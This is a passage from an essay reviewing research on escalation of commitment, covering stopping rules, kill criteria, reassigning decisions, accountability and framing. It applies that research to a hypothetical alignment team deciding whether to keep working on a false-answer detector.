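A 1989 field study also gives some reason for caution about making failure less threatening. Dunegan and colleagues tested two of Staw's recommendations in a working organisation instead of a classroom, and found that reducing a project's risk of failure did not reduce escalation. Reducing the risk of failure is slightly different from making failure less threatening, since an unlikely failure can still be humiliating. But the result suggests that advice based on studies of students may not carry over to people at work.

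In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) ran controlled experiments with senior executives and found a strong bias towards staying with new products that had failed. They then tested five aids to reduce this bias. Asking executives to commit at launch to a stopping rule of their own did little. Committing them to a rule they had not written worked much better, as did bringing in a new decision-maker to choose whether to continue.

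Giving the executives better information did not help much either, so they probably continued because they discounted the bad news, not because they lacked it. A stopping rule does not prevent this, because somebody still has to decide whether its condition has been met.

The detector's researchers could do this in many ways without lying. Suppose their rule is to stop if the detector catches fewer than 80% of false answers. They could lower its alarm threshold, so that it catches more false answers but also flags more true ones. They could leave out the very long answers, arguing that no detector could be expected to handle them. They could report the best of 20 training runs. Each choice has a respectable reason, and researchers who want to continue will find these reasons more persuasive when the score is 78% than when it is 82%.

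### Why the results may differ

The comparison between the rules the executives set themselves and the rules they were given is the most useful evidence here, because it comes from the same research on the same kind of people. It suggests that whoever runs a project should not write its stopping rule alone.

People are usually most optimistic at the start, so they may choose a stopping condition they never expect to meet. They may also feel free to amend a rule they wrote themselves, since nobody else has to agree.

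The two studies don't show why minimum targets succeeded in one and self-written rules failed in the other. The participants and tasks differed, and the clarity of the results may have differed too. Simonson and Staw's technique also tied the target to a consequence, a change in policy, which leaves less to decide afterwards than a rule that only defines when a product is in trouble.

Research on goals gives some support to setting precise targets. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier study of software projects, in which people were less willing to continue a troubled project if its original goal had been specific or extremely difficult. They also cite experiments in which harder goals made people more persistent, but only until the goal began to look impossible. A target of 90% could therefore make the pair try harder at 84% and give up sooner at 60%, which would be roughly right.

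Limits that people set for themselves seem especially weak in a contest. Hafenbrädl and Woike (2018), in *Competitive escalation and interventions*, ran three experiments with 1,229 people based on the dollar auction, a game in which the loser also pays. Suppose two people are bidding for €10, and one bids €9 and the other then bids €10. If the first bidder quits, she loses €9, but if she bids €11 and wins, she loses only €1. Her rival can then reason the same way, and the bids keep rising. Without an intervention, most participants, including experienced managers, bid more than the prize was worth.

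Asking people to set an exit limit before the auction did not prevent this, although similar goal-setting had reduced escalation in ordinary investment tasks. Hafenbrädl and Woike attribute this to people failing, while calm, to foresee how a contest will feel. A research team racing another to the same result may be in a similar position. Its members could agree in January to give up in June, then hear a rumour in June that the other team is a month from publishing and want to continue.

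### Planning to think instead of planning to stop

A stopping rule can require reconsidering a project rather than ending it, which is less rigid but leaves more to the judgement of people who may be biased.

Psychologists have compared planning to change course with planning to reconsider, using if-then plans, in which someone decides in advance what she will do in a particular situation. Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, describe a 2007 experiment in which people chose a strategy for a knowledge test. Some planned to switch strategies if they got disappointing feedback, while others planned to think about how their strategy had been going. After a poor overall result, those who had planned to switch did so whether their recent answers had been getting better or worse. Those who had planned to think were more likely to keep their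 strategy if their answers had been improving.

The feedback was invented, so neither group was right. Thinking again let people use more of the evidence, which is the argument for a review. But the detector's researchers would also point to recent improvement if they wanted to continue, even if each gain was half the size of the last.

Doerflinger and colleagues then asked whether a plan to think hard, without instructions about what to consider, would reduce escalation. In their first experiment, 83 people took a version of Staw's case about a company with two divisions. All of them adopted the goal of making good decisions, and some also wrote three times, "If the situation looks unfavorable, then I will deliberate thoroughly!" After choosing one division and learning how it had done, the participants split another €8 million between the two.

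People who had made the plan and received bad news invested less in their original division than the other three groups combined (d = 0.59). But the plan did not clearly make people more sensitive to the news, because it also seemed to lower investment after good results, and the difference between the two effects was far from significant. Doerflinger and colleagues acknowledge this and say it is safer to conclude that the plan made people less attached to their first choice whatever the feedback.

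The next two experiments used real money and the simplified poker game that the Konstanz researchers later adapted to study responsibility. Players started each of 40 rounds with 310 points and could see their own cards and the computer's. They paid to reveal five shared cards one at a time, at prices that rose from 10 points to 160. They could stop at any time and keep what they had not spent. If they paid for all five cards, they got 620 points if they won and nothing if they lost. A player who stopped just before the last card kept 160 points, so paying for that card was worthwhile only if the chance of losing was below about 74%.

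In the second experiment, some of the 63 students planned to deliberate when things looked bad, and the others planned to decide quickly and spontaneously. Those who planned to deliberate followed the odds more closely. According to the fitted model, they were more likely than the others to continue when the chance of losing was below about 76%, and less likely when it was above that. This is close to ideal, because they would abandon fewer good rounds and continue fewer bad ones.

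This might only show that planning to be hasty is a bad idea. The third experiment therefore added a group with no plan, and told the planners to deliberate or be spontaneous whenever a new card appeared. It had 102 participants, about half of them still at secondary school. The table shows the fitted model's estimate of how often a typical player in each group would have paid for another card.

| Plan | 50% chance of losing | 90% chance of losing |
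|---|---|---|
| Deliberate thoroughly | 88% | 65% |
| Decide spontaneously | 90% | 73% |
| No plan | 91% | 74% |

With a 90% chance of losing, people should nearly always have stopped, and the plan to deliberate helped. With a 50% chance, continuing was right at every stage, and the plan made people slightly more likely to quit. So the third experiment did not repeat the most attractive feature of the second. The difference between the two kinds of plan in how closely people followed the odds was only just significant (p = 0.048). Doerflinger and colleagues do not report a direct test of planning to deliberate against having no plan, which is the comparison that matters to someone deciding whether to make such a plan.

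Even players who planned to deliberate thoroughly took an average of only 3.37 seconds over each decision, compared with 3.15 seconds for those with no plan. A research team can spend a day on a review, and the experiments give little evidence on whether that much thought would reduce self-justification or allow more of it.

*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, the later Konstanz study, explains why the quitting in the left-hand column matters, although it did not test stopping rules. It traced both mistakes to the same influences, such as responsibility for earlier payments, so any remedy that just weakens commitment will reduce one mistake and increase the other. To improve decisions, a rule has to make people respond more to the evidence.

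### Budgets that end good projects

The main objection to fixed limits is that they can make people stop too early. In *Escalation and De-Escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* (1995), the psychologist Chip Heath argued that people set mental budgets, track their spending, and tend to quit when the budget runs out, even if the next step would bring more than it cost. On this account, people escalate mainly when they have not set a budget or cannot easily track their spending.

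Heath claims that sunk costs push people towards stopping, whereas the usual view is that they push people towards continuing. In both cases, past spending influences the decision when it should not. Suppose the detector's researchers allowed themselves 30 person-months and have used them all. They now have an even chance of reaching 90% with four more. Those four months are worth an expected 20 units on the detector and 4 elsewhere, so by refusing to exceed the budget they would lose an expected 16 units.

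A budget is set by comparing a project's total cost with its total benefit, whereas under the forward-looking rule only the remaining cost and benefit count. Near the end of a project, the two methods can lead to very different conclusions. This would explain why some of the project staff in the South African study stopped at month 9, when most of the cost had already been incurred.

Three studies in *Mental Budgeting and Consumer Decisions* (Heath and Soll, 1996) suggested that budgeting can lead people to buy less than they would want. People often set a budget for a category such as entertainment, but they cannot foresee every opportunity, so they may set aside too much or too little. Someone who has spent the month's entertainment money may turn down a cheap ticket to a concert she would love. A research budget has the same weakness, because people set it when they know least about the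 project.

Heath's evidence suggests that people should still set budgets, but use them to trigger a decision about the remaining work. It also suggests that budgets won't restrain a team that doesn't track what it uses. A team gets a bill for computing but may have no record of how many months its members have worked on a project. A limit on computing costs could then end a good project while a bad one continues to take up two people's time.

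Stopping a good project may also harm later decisions, since the managers studied by Nickel and colleagues were more willing to fund a doubtful project after wrongly stopping one than after wrongly continuing one. If a strict rule made the pair drop a detector that another team then got to 92%, the pair might pay less attention to their next rule.

### Writing a rule for the detector

Real tests are rarely as conclusive as the one imagined at the start. Suppose the detector does fairly well after four person-months, the pair spend the remaining eight, and the detector scores 84% at the deadline.

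A bad rule would be "We will stop after 12 more person-months if we are not making good progress." The score has risen from 73.5% to 84%, which the pair can truthfully call good progress. But a detector below 90% is useless to them, and the rule does not require them to estimate what another six points would take. It would also have let them continue at 79%. A rule that permits continuing after almost any result is no better than having none, and may be worse, because it lets the pair tell their funder that they have one.

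The team could instead write, "We will stop after 12 more person-months unless the detector scores at least 90%." This rule is clear, and at 84% they would have to stop. It is also open to Heath's objection, because they would have to stop even if they had just found the cause of most of the remaining errors and could fix it in a week.

A better rule has more parts:

- **Measurement.** The pair choose their final design before the test. A colleague who does not work on the project trains it five times, tests each version on 2,000 false answers that the pair have never seen, and reports the average. The detector may flag no more than 5% of true answers.
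- **Clear results.** If the average is 90% or more, they finish. If it is below 80%, they stop.
- **Results in between.** The colleague estimates the chance of reaching 90% with four more person-months. The pair continue only if it is above 0.10, since those months would yield 4 units elsewhere and success is worth 40.
- **Limit.** They can have one extension and no more.

The number of test questions matters because a small test gives an imprecise estimate. If the detector caught 84% of 200 false answers, its true rate could plausibly be from 79% to 89%. With 2,000 false answers, the range would be about 82% to 86%. The limit on false alarms matters because a detector that flagged everything would catch 100% of false answers and be useless.

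At 84%, the colleague decides, based on the chance that further work will succeed. If most of the misses have one known cause, she might put that chance at 0.40. Four more months on the detector would then be worth 16 units, and the pair should continue. If instead each gain has been half the size of the one before and the last was a single point, the score will probably level off at about 85%. She might then put the chance at 0.03, and they should stop.

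This rule can fail too. The colleague may be a friend, and the 0.10 threshold is so low that they could easily give an estimate of 0.15 as a favour. The limit on extensions is therefore probably more useful than the estimate.

Suppose ten teams reach their deadlines at 84%. Two of them would get to 90% with four more person-months and the other eight never will, but nobody can tell which two. A strict rule would stop all ten, and their next 40 person-months would yield 40 units elsewhere. Giving every team one extension would yield 80 units from the two that succeed, a gain of 40 over the strict rule. If the other eight then took a second extension, they would give up 32 units they could have produced elsewhere, reducing the gain to 8. A third extension would leave a loss of 24 relative to the strict rule.

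The deadline should also be the latest time to reconsider, because researchers can't foresee every reason to stop or continue when they set a rule in advance. If somebody else publishes a simple method in March that catches 92% of false answers, the pair have no reason to carry on until their review in June.

### Kill criteria in companies and laboratories

Companies call conditions like these kill criteria. Many companies develop new products in stages, with a review, or "gate", between stages where managers decide whether to fund the next one. This is supposed to keep early commitments small and end bad projects before they become expensive.

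But companies often take projects past these reviews even when the forecasts are ominous, as Schmidt (1996) notes in *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*. Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, examined how this happened at Sony Ericsson, a former mobile phone maker. In the early stages, so much was uncertain that managers could hardly prove a business case wrong. Later they could have, but by then people were focused on finishing the product and were reluctant to update the case. When somebody did lower a forecast, the project got more attention from the organisation, which seemed to make cancellation less likely.

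That attention can undermine a rule that calls for a meeting when a project misses a target, because senior people may respond by offering advice, staff or more time to rescue the project. Some rescues will be worthwhile, but if every missed target leads to one, the gates protect the projects they were meant to stop. This evidence comes from a single company, though, and cannot show how many of the surviving phones should have been cancelled.

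The way a review presents its information may help. Behrens and Ernst (2014), in *What Keeps Managers Away from a Losing Course of Action?*, ran an experiment with 137 research and development managers who decided whether to continue funding a project going through such gates. Visual decision aids and advice from a consultant each made them less likely to continue. The pair could similarly plot each score against the 90% target and the person-months spent, so that a flattening curve is easy to see.

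Alignment researchers at Google DeepMind have suggested trying each approach to a hard problem only briefly, which gives each method a small time budget. The company's interpretability team spent six months tracking how accurately sparse autoencoders could reconstruct a model's activations. A time limit alone would not have shown the team whether to stop during that period. A kill criterion would have needed a practical test, such as the team's later comparison with a linear probe.

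Such a criterion is harder to write for a research agenda that aims at understanding. A team that wants to know how language models represent truth could commit to the claim that within a year its account will predict how a model's answers change when someone alters particular internal numbers, and will do so better than a simple statistical method in at least 35 of 50 new cases. Failure would not prove the account wrong, but it would give the team an agreed reason to reconsider. The risk is that researchers will choose questions because they are easy to test, the habit Wentworth complains about.

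None of the studies described here compared real research teams that were given kill criteria with teams that were not, and none of their participants were alignment researchers. The evidence comes from experiments in which students, executives and managers made decisions, and from one company's history. A funder could make this comparison fairly cheaply by asking a randomly chosen half of its new grantees to agree on a stopping rule with an outside colleague. Independent assessors would then judge whether each decision to continue or stop was right given the evidence available at the time. Counting how many projects ended would not be enough, because a rule that made everyone quit at the first bad result would score very well.

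## Changing who decides and how they are judged

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin tested ways to stop executives from persisting with failed products, and letting somebody new decide was one of the few that clearly helped. An organisation can also change how it judges the people who decide, or make failure less damaging for them. Management writers have recommended these remedies since the 1980s, mostly on the assumption that people persist to justify themselves. Research has not supported that assumption well, and each remedy can also lead people to abandon good projects.

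### Giving the decision to somebody else

In 1987 Barry Staw and Jerry Ross advised companies to replace managers partway through a project, or to have different people make the initial and later decisions, since a successor has no earlier mistake to admit.

The best evidence for changing who decides comes from banks. When a borrower gets into trouble, a bank can set money aside for the expected loss (a provision) or write the loan off. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that turnover among senior executives predicted both provisions and write-offs. Bad loans did not predict turnover, so the banks were probably not just dismissing executives whose loans had failed.

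These were real decisions with money at stake, which is rare in this literature. But the study does not show that the new executives judged the loans better. A new executive has a selfish reason to write off doubtful loans quickly, because people will blame her predecessor for the losses and credit her with any money the bank later recovers. The new executives may have written off some loans too soon.

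*Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002), a study of commercial lending, found that closer monitoring and a change of decision-maker both reduced escalation. However, a different side effect was that some lenders resisted downgrading borrowers who were getting riskier, because a downgrade would have triggered the intervention.

The same could happen with the false-answer detector. Suppose its funder sends in an outside reviewer whenever the two researchers put their chance of success below 0.30. They believe it is 0.29 but report 0.32 to avoid the review, so the funder gets neither the review nor an honest forecast.

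Experiments have given the remedy less support. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested it by giving a vignette to 123 employees with managerial experience at an engineering firm, although the study is sometimes cited as a test in a working organisation. In the story, the firm had spent $60,000 of the $100,000 it had set aside to win a $1 million sale, but the client now seemed likely to choose a competitor. Spending the last $40,000 would give a 20% chance of recovering the whole $100,000. Half the employees read that they had authorised the spending themselves, and the rest read that a predecessor had.

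Stopping was the better choice on average, because a 20% chance of $100,000 is worth only $20,000. Yet 30 of the 60 employees in the first group continued, as did 26 of the 58 who answered in the second. Changing the decision-maker made almost no difference overall.

The researchers also asked for the lowest chance of success at which people would spend the money. The right answer is 40%, since $40,000 is 40% of $100,000. The 58 people who had inherited the project gave an average of about 40%, but their answers had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, so many were far too willing to continue and many were far too willing to stop. An organisation that appoints one successor could therefore get someone who errs badly in either direction.

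Preferences may explain some of this variation. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) found that people who agreed with the first choice but had not made it reinvested about as much as those who had. If that is right, replacing the decision-maker helps only when the new one likes the project less than the old one did.

*Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?* (Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2022) repeated and extended Staw's study, with mixed results. Any benefit from changing the decision-maker may also wear off, because a successor who decides to continue has made a choice of her own. At the next review she will be in the position the founder was in.

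Successors may also feel responsible for a choice they did not make. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009) tested this in three experiments in *Vicarious Entrapment*. In the first, 55 students read that a previous participant had invested in the company division that then did worse. Some had to imagine his thoughts and feelings, while others had to stay objective. Those who took his perspective put more of the next $10 million into the same division (d = 0.58). The second experiment, with 54 students, found a similar effect on how generously people treated a disappointing employee someone else had hired.

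In the third experiment, 33 economics students wrote about a time they had worked either with others or alone, then took over a stranger's investment. Those who had written about teamwork invested more in the stranger's failing division (d = 0.96) and felt worse about themselves when they learned how it had done. The experiments are tiny, and two use Staw's case, which has failed to produce escalation in larger samples. Still, they raise a reasonable worry about small fields, where the obvious successor is often the founder's friend or former student.

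Teams that get a new leader and review their earlier results seem to change their strategy more than teams that keep their old leader, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School. A large change is an improvement only if the old strategy was wrong.

### Judging the decision or its result

Outcome accountability means being judged on how a decision turned out. It can give people a reason to continue a bad project, since a project that is still running has not failed yet. Suppose the funder will praise the detector researchers if the detector works, which is worth 10 units to them, and blame them if it fails or they switch projects, which is worth −10. If they switch, they get 12 − 10 = 2. If they continue, they get 50p − 10(1 − p), which is greater than 2 whenever p is above 0.20. Without the praise and blame, their threshold for continuing would be 0.30.

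The distortion arises because the funder judges only the detector. If the funder judged everything the pair produced with the 12 person-months, including the other project, the threshold would go back to 0.30.

Process accountability means judging people on how they made a decision. Researchers would get equal credit for stopping or continuing if they had good reasons. In theory, this removes the incentive to postpone failure and should make them look for weaknesses in their own case before someone else does.

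Simonson and Staw (1992) reported that process accountability reduced escalation, while outcome accountability tended to increase it. In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) aimed to build on this result by studying how the two kinds of accountability combine. Their first experiment kept as close as possible to the original materials and procedure but reproduced neither effect. Their second experiment had more participants and a stronger form of accountability than the 1992 study, and again neither kind made a difference.

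Accountability may need time to work. Moser, Wolff and Soucek argue in *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique* that people who expect to explain themselves will first want more information, which they can often get only by continuing. Accountability should therefore make them more willing to stop, but only after several rounds of bad news.

To test this, they asked students to play a manager at a chemical company who was mentoring a trainee. At each of eight stages, the students saw the titles of five or six reports about him, most of them negative, and could open any of them. They then decided whether to keep, dismiss or transfer him. Some students read that the personnel department had selected the trainee, and others that they had selected him themselves. A third group also read that they had selected him, but expected to explain to a committee of experts how they had made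 their decisions.

The researchers analysed data from 76 students, who on average kept the trainee until about the fourth stage. Those who had selected him and did not have to explain themselves kept him longest. The differences were clearer from the third stage onwards, as Moser and colleagues had predicted. But their main tests either compare the group that kept him longest with the other two combined or assume a particular order among all three, so they do not isolate the effect of accountability. With so few students, the result could also easily change in a larger sample.

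The students' choice of reports to read provides better support. Those who expected to explain themselves were less likely to favour the positive reports than those who had selected the trainee but had nobody to answer to. This advantage was strongest early on, though, and the students in general became more inclined to read good news the longer they kept the trainee.

The 2021 experiments might have found no effect because accountability works only through repeated decisions. But that would make the 1992 result harder to explain, since that experiment used nearly the same materials. There is currently little reason to expect a team to make better decisions just because someone will ask how it made them.

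Asking for reasons can still help the person who asks. If the pair must write down why they put their chances at 0.40, their funder can see whether they noticed that each gain was half the previous one.

### Making failure less costly

Reassurance is the easiest way to make failure less damaging for the decision-maker, but the vignette at the engineering firm suggests that it can backfire. Barton and colleagues varied who had authorised the spending. They also told half of the employees that this person had shown good judgement, and the other half that the person had shown poor judgement and that people could view the result as a disaster.

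| Who authorised the spending, and how the story judged them | Continued at a 20% chance | Average lowest chance at which they would continue |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, good judgement | 21 of 31 (68%) | 29% |
| The participant, poor judgement | 9 of 29 (31%) | 49% |
| A predecessor, good judgement | 11 of 28 (39%) | 41% |
| A predecessor, poor judgement | 15 of 30 (50%) | 40% |

People who were responsible for the original decision and were told they had judged well were the most likely to continue, although Staw and Ross had expected reassurance to make stopping easier. People who had been criticised thought spending more was riskier than those who had been praised did, even though the stated odds were the same. Those who were praised may have taken approval of their original decision as encouragement about the project.

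Barton and colleagues conclude that companies should keep the original managers and describe disappointing results in negative terms, but they ignore half of their own data. Projects were worth continuing if their chance of success was at least 40%, yet people who had been criticised would not continue below 49%. Although criticism made people less likely to continue bad projects, a manager who followed the advice would also abandon good ones with a chance of success between 40% and 49%.

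The last column also leaves out 18 people who gave the same answer whatever the odds, of whom 14 would have continued and four would have stopped. The wording of the choice changed along with the feedback. People who got favourable feedback read about saving $40,000, while the others read about accepting a loss of $60,000. Prospect theory predicts that people gamble more when a choice is described as a loss, so the wording alone is unlikely to explain why the criticised managers gambled less.

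Long-term funding reduces the consequences of failure more than kind words do. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared life scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity that funds people instead of projects, with similarly accomplished scientists who depended on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI tolerated early failure and let its scientists change direction freely. The NIH grants had shorter review cycles and required scientists to say in advance what they would deliver.

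The HHMI scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate and moved into new topics more often. They also published more papers that did badly by the scientists' own earlier standards, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

HHMI picks scientists it expects to do well, so some of the difference may come from its choices rather than its funding. To address this, Azoulay and his co-authors used winners of prestigious early-career prizes as a comparison group, gave more weight to those who most resembled HHMI's appointees, and compared changes in each group's output over time. This accounts for differences that appear in a publication record, but not for everything the selection panel knew. If the panel could tell which of two equally successful scientists was about to make a discovery, HHMI's scientists would do better even if the funding had no effect.

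An HHMI appointment also brings prestige and generous support, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tolerating failure. It also did not measure whether people stopped projects at the right time. The comparison is fairly good evidence that patient funding suits exploratory research, but only indirect evidence that it reduces escalation.

### What chemists do

For *Sunk‐Cost Bias and Knowing When to Terminate a Research Project*, Elaine Perignat and Fraser Fleming interviewed 11 chemists from the pharmaceutical industry and eight from universities, all at least midway through their careers. The two groups described very different ways of ending a project.

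Managers at drug companies ask for the next "kill experiment", the one most likely to show that a drug will not work. Several companies reward people for ending a project as well as for finding a drug. One chemist's first employer gave awards to anyone who showed with clear data that a project was not worth pursuing. Committees with members from several specialties, such as biology and toxicology, review each drug at fixed points.

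These arrangements can fail when somebody powerful wants a project to continue. One interviewee described a project that lasted another year because a senior physician was emotionally invested in it. The arrangements can also fail to protect promising projects. After many companies had failed to treat Alzheimer's disease, some dropped all their neuroscience projects "regardless of how promising things looked".

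University chemists rarely have anything as formal, though most of those interviewed reviewed their projects every one to six months. The head of the laboratory usually decides whether to continue a project and is also responsible for training the students who do the work. When a reaction fails, she often cannot tell whether the idea was bad or the student made a mistake. One professor described giving a stalled project to a new student, who got it to work within two weeks.

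That story suggests another use for a new person. The detector's researchers could ask an engineer who has never worked on it to rebuild their best design from its description. If she also gets about 73.5%, a mistake in their code probably isn't holding it back. If she gets 85%, the approach is better than it looked.

University chemists can also redefine success more easily. If a project does not reach its original goal, they can point to an unexpected finding or to what the student learned. Perignat and Fleming worry that this lets people recast any case of sunk-cost bias as a success. Sometimes the new goal is better, and one way to check is to ask whether anybody would have funded the project for that goal at the start.

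Some professors were proud of having persisted, and one spoke of an "inability to let go of a project that ultimately became tremendously successful". Like the story of Edison's light bulb, such accounts leave out the people whose persistence failed. The interviewees were also found through recommendations from other scientists, and nobody checked whether the companies' methods led to better decisions, so the interviews are much more useful for describing what people do than for testing whether it works.

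### Whether killing projects early pays

AstraZeneca, a British-Swedish drug company, made a similar change when it revised its research strategy in 2011, after several years of being less productive than the industry average. It began to judge each project on five questions, including whether it had the right biological target and the right patients, and encouraged what it called truth-seeking instead of pushing as many drugs forward as possible. In a 2018 article in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, its scientists reported that the share of candidate drugs that successfully completed the final phase of clinical trials had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

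This is a large improvement, but the company changed many things at once and there was no comparison group. A success rate also leaves out good projects that a company stops before they become candidates. Suppose a company has 100 possible drugs, of which 10 would succeed. If it takes all of them forward, its success rate is 10%. If it takes only 30 forward, including six of the good ones, its success rate doubles to 20%, but it ends up with four fewer drugs. Being stricter was still right if the money saved produces more than four drugs elsewhere, but the success rate alone cannot show whether it does.

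Drug companies have two reasons to stop early that many alignment teams lack. Fewer than 10% of drugs that enter clinical trials reach the market, so a decision to stop is usually correct. Trials also cost far more than the laboratory work before them, so stopping early avoids the largest expense. By contrast, nobody knows what share of alignment projects deserve to continue, and the detector project needs 12 more person-months of work at the same rate as before.

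Rewards for stopping are therefore easy to set too high. When admitting failure felt as bad as losing 8 units, the pair's threshold fell to 0.25. A reward for stopping worth 2.4 units would bring it back to 0.30. A reward of 8 units, which might seem the natural amount, would raise it to about 0.42, so they would abandon the detector even if it had a 0.40 chance of success.

It would be safer to reward the pair for running the experiment that settles the question, whatever it shows. They would get the same credit for a test that ended work on the detector as for one that showed it could reach 90%.

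### Devil's advocates

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against a plan. In 1988 the management scholar Charles Schwenk proposed using one to make decision-makers question their assumptions about a failing project. Pala, Vriens and Vennix, in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, describe the experimental support for his idea as marginal. People may easily discount an objection when they know the speaker had to make it. Perignat and Fleming instead recommend protecting people who really do disagree, which seems sensible, but their interviews could not test it.

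Pala and colleagues tested a less confrontational approach. Business students supported a supermarket's discount strategy, learned that it was doing badly and then decided how much of €1 million to invest in it. Students who got no help invested about €624,000 on average, compared with €489,000 for those given a list of the factors affecting the business and €433,000 for those given a diagram of how the factors influenced one another. Only the diagram had a statistically significant effect. The experiment does not show which amount was right, so the aids may have improved the students' judgement or only made them more cautious.

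An advocate who argues only for stopping has the same problem. The detector's researchers could ask one colleague to make the best case for stopping and another the best case for continuing, and ask each what result would change their mind.

### What a small team or a funder could copy

Bringing in someone new to make the decision takes much less time than bringing in someone new to lead the work. If a new project leader needed three person-months to learn how the detector works, finishing it would take 15 person-months instead of 12. The threshold would rise from 0.30 to 0.375, and a project worth finishing under its founders might no longer be worth finishing. A colleague who reads the results and makes the decision needs only a few days. In the alignment groups that cut back their research, the people who had chosen the work ended it themselves, so there is no good case for routinely replacing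 founders.

Which colleague the team chooses matters more than whether she is new to the project, since an outsider could be a former student who admires the method or a rival who wants its funding. Before showing candidates any results, the team could describe the detector and the alternative project and ask each candidate which she would have funded. A candidate who finds the choice difficult is probably the best judge. If everybody in a small field has a strong opinion, two judges with opposite opinions are better than one. The founders should still be able to correct the judges' factual mistakes.

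Perignat and Fleming recommend review groups of about twelve people, because groups of three or four tend to seek consensus. For the detector, a one-day review by twelve people would take about 0.6 person-months, which would yield 0.6 units elsewhere. If a wrong decision would lose 4 units, the review is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right decision by at least 15 percentage points. A one-day review by three people would need to raise it by only about 4 points.

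Funders could avoid the problem in the lending study by selecting projects for review regardless of whether their teams report bad news. Suppose a funder supports 20 projects and can pay for five outside reviews a year. If it reviews the five with the worst forecasts, every team has a reason to submit an optimistic forecast. If it instead picks five at random, a team can't avoid review by hiding its doubts, though some troubled projects will go unreviewed that year.

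A funder could also promise that teams which stop for good reasons will keep their remaining money for other work. The HHMI comparison gives some support to this kind of patience, and the promise does not depend on how anyone feels about past decisions. The promise should also cover teams that continue for good reasons, because researchers will learn to stop if only the teams that stop are sure of support.

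## Training, reframing and advice from AI models

Only someone with authority over a project can introduce new judges, new incentives or protected funding. Researchers can also try to change how they themselves think about the project, which takes few resources and needs nobody's permission.

### Learning the rule and giving reasons

Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett (1990), in *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life*, gave students a short lesson in economic rules of choice, including the rule to ignore sunk costs. The students applied the rules to unfamiliar problems and later reported using them in their own lives. Fennema and Perkins (2008) found that people with more business training made better decisions about sunk costs. But people who choose business courses may have reasoned that way already, and the meta-analysis by Roth and colleagues found no significant reduction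 in the sunk-cost effect among people familiar with economics.

Training on sunk costs also does not help with the hardest part of the decision, which is estimating the project's chance of success. The two researchers with the false-answer detector already know that their threshold is 0.30, but they struggle to tell whether the detector's chance of success is 0.25 or 0.35.

Having to give a reason might make people use what they know. In one experiment in *The feeling of throwing good money after bad* (Dijkstra and Hong, 2019), 128 Americans answered five sunk-cost scenarios online. Half had to think about each decision for a minute and write down one reason before answering. On a scale from 1 (the sunk-cost option) to 6 (the forward-looking option), they averaged 4.75, compared with 4.42 for the others. The difference was about 0.35 standard deviations, on the border of statistical significance.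 However, the researchers had told the other half not to think too much, so the experiment may only show that haste makes decisions worse.

### Changing how the choice is described

There is better evidence for reminding people what else the money could do. Northcraft and Neale (1986) reported that people were less willing to continue a failing project when its description explicitly mentioned the alternative use of the funds, and Sleesman and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their 2012 meta-analysis. The reminder gives people a number they need to apply the forward-looking rule, so it can improve a decision instead of just making them more cautious.

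It can also mislead them, because nobody has yet run into the problems of a project that hasn't started. If the pair's other project would yield 10 units but they write down 14, their threshold for continuing the detector rises from 0.25 to 0.35. They should examine the new idea as critically as the old one.

Another approach changes only whether continuing or stopping counts as taking action. After bad news, people may feel they should act, whatever the action is. Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, tested this with a version of the radar-plane story. Some participants read that the project would end unless they acted to authorise more money. Others read that the company had already approved the whole budget, so the project would continue unless they acted to stop it. In two of the experiments, a third group read the usual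 wording, which does not specify which option counts as acting. The table shows each group's average willingness to continue, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Participants | Continuing is the action | Stopping is the action | Usual wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 students in Hong Kong | 57 | 40 | – |
| 166 Americans online | 54 | 45 | – |
| 299 Americans online | 50 | 39 | 42 |
| 229 students in Hong Kong | 54 | 47 | 42 |

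Across the four experiments, people were more willing to continue when continuing was the action (d = 0.37). For the last experiment, this figure uses the answers students gave after imagining how they would feel about success and failure. With their first answers, which are in the table, the overall d would be about 0.33.

The last column, which matters most to anyone hoping to use the technique, shows that describing stopping as an action made no clear difference compared with the usual wording. This is probably because most people already thought that ending the project would take an action. The experiments give stronger support for avoiding descriptions that make continuing sound decisive. For example, "launch phase two of the detector" is riskier wording than "spend 12 more months on the detector".

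The result also raises doubt about whether grants that lapse unless somebody renews them make stopping easier, since in the experiments this arrangement made people keener to continue. A real renewal takes work, though, which could discourage people from asking for one. Feldman and Wong warn against strong conclusions because they used one imaginary project throughout.

In 2011 Daniel Molden and Chin Ming Hui asked some volunteers to write about their hopes and aspirations, and others about their duties and obligations, before reading about a similar plane. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Thoughts of Hopes, Opportunities Keep People From Clinging to Failing Investments*, those who wrote about hopes were more likely to abandon the plane. Molden suggests that they were more alert to what else the last $1 million could achieve.

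Thinking about gains could just as easily encourage someone to continue. *Framing and self-responsibility modulate brain activities in decision escalation* suggests that describing outcomes positively may lead people to believe that a project will succeed. In the study by Nickel and colleagues, managers who focused on gains also escalated more after wrongly stopping a project. The pair would probably do better to write about what the other project could achieve than about their hopes in general, which may include hopes for the detector.

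### Changing how people feel

If people persist to protect their self-image, reminding them of their other strengths should make it easier to stop. Sivanathan and colleagues tested this in *The Promise and Peril of Self-Affirmation in De-Escalation of Commitment* (2008). Affirming something unrelated to the decision reduced escalation, but affirming people's decision-making skill increased it, much as praise seemed to do at the engineering firm. So a friend who wants to help the detector's researchers before a review should not start by praising their eye for a good project.

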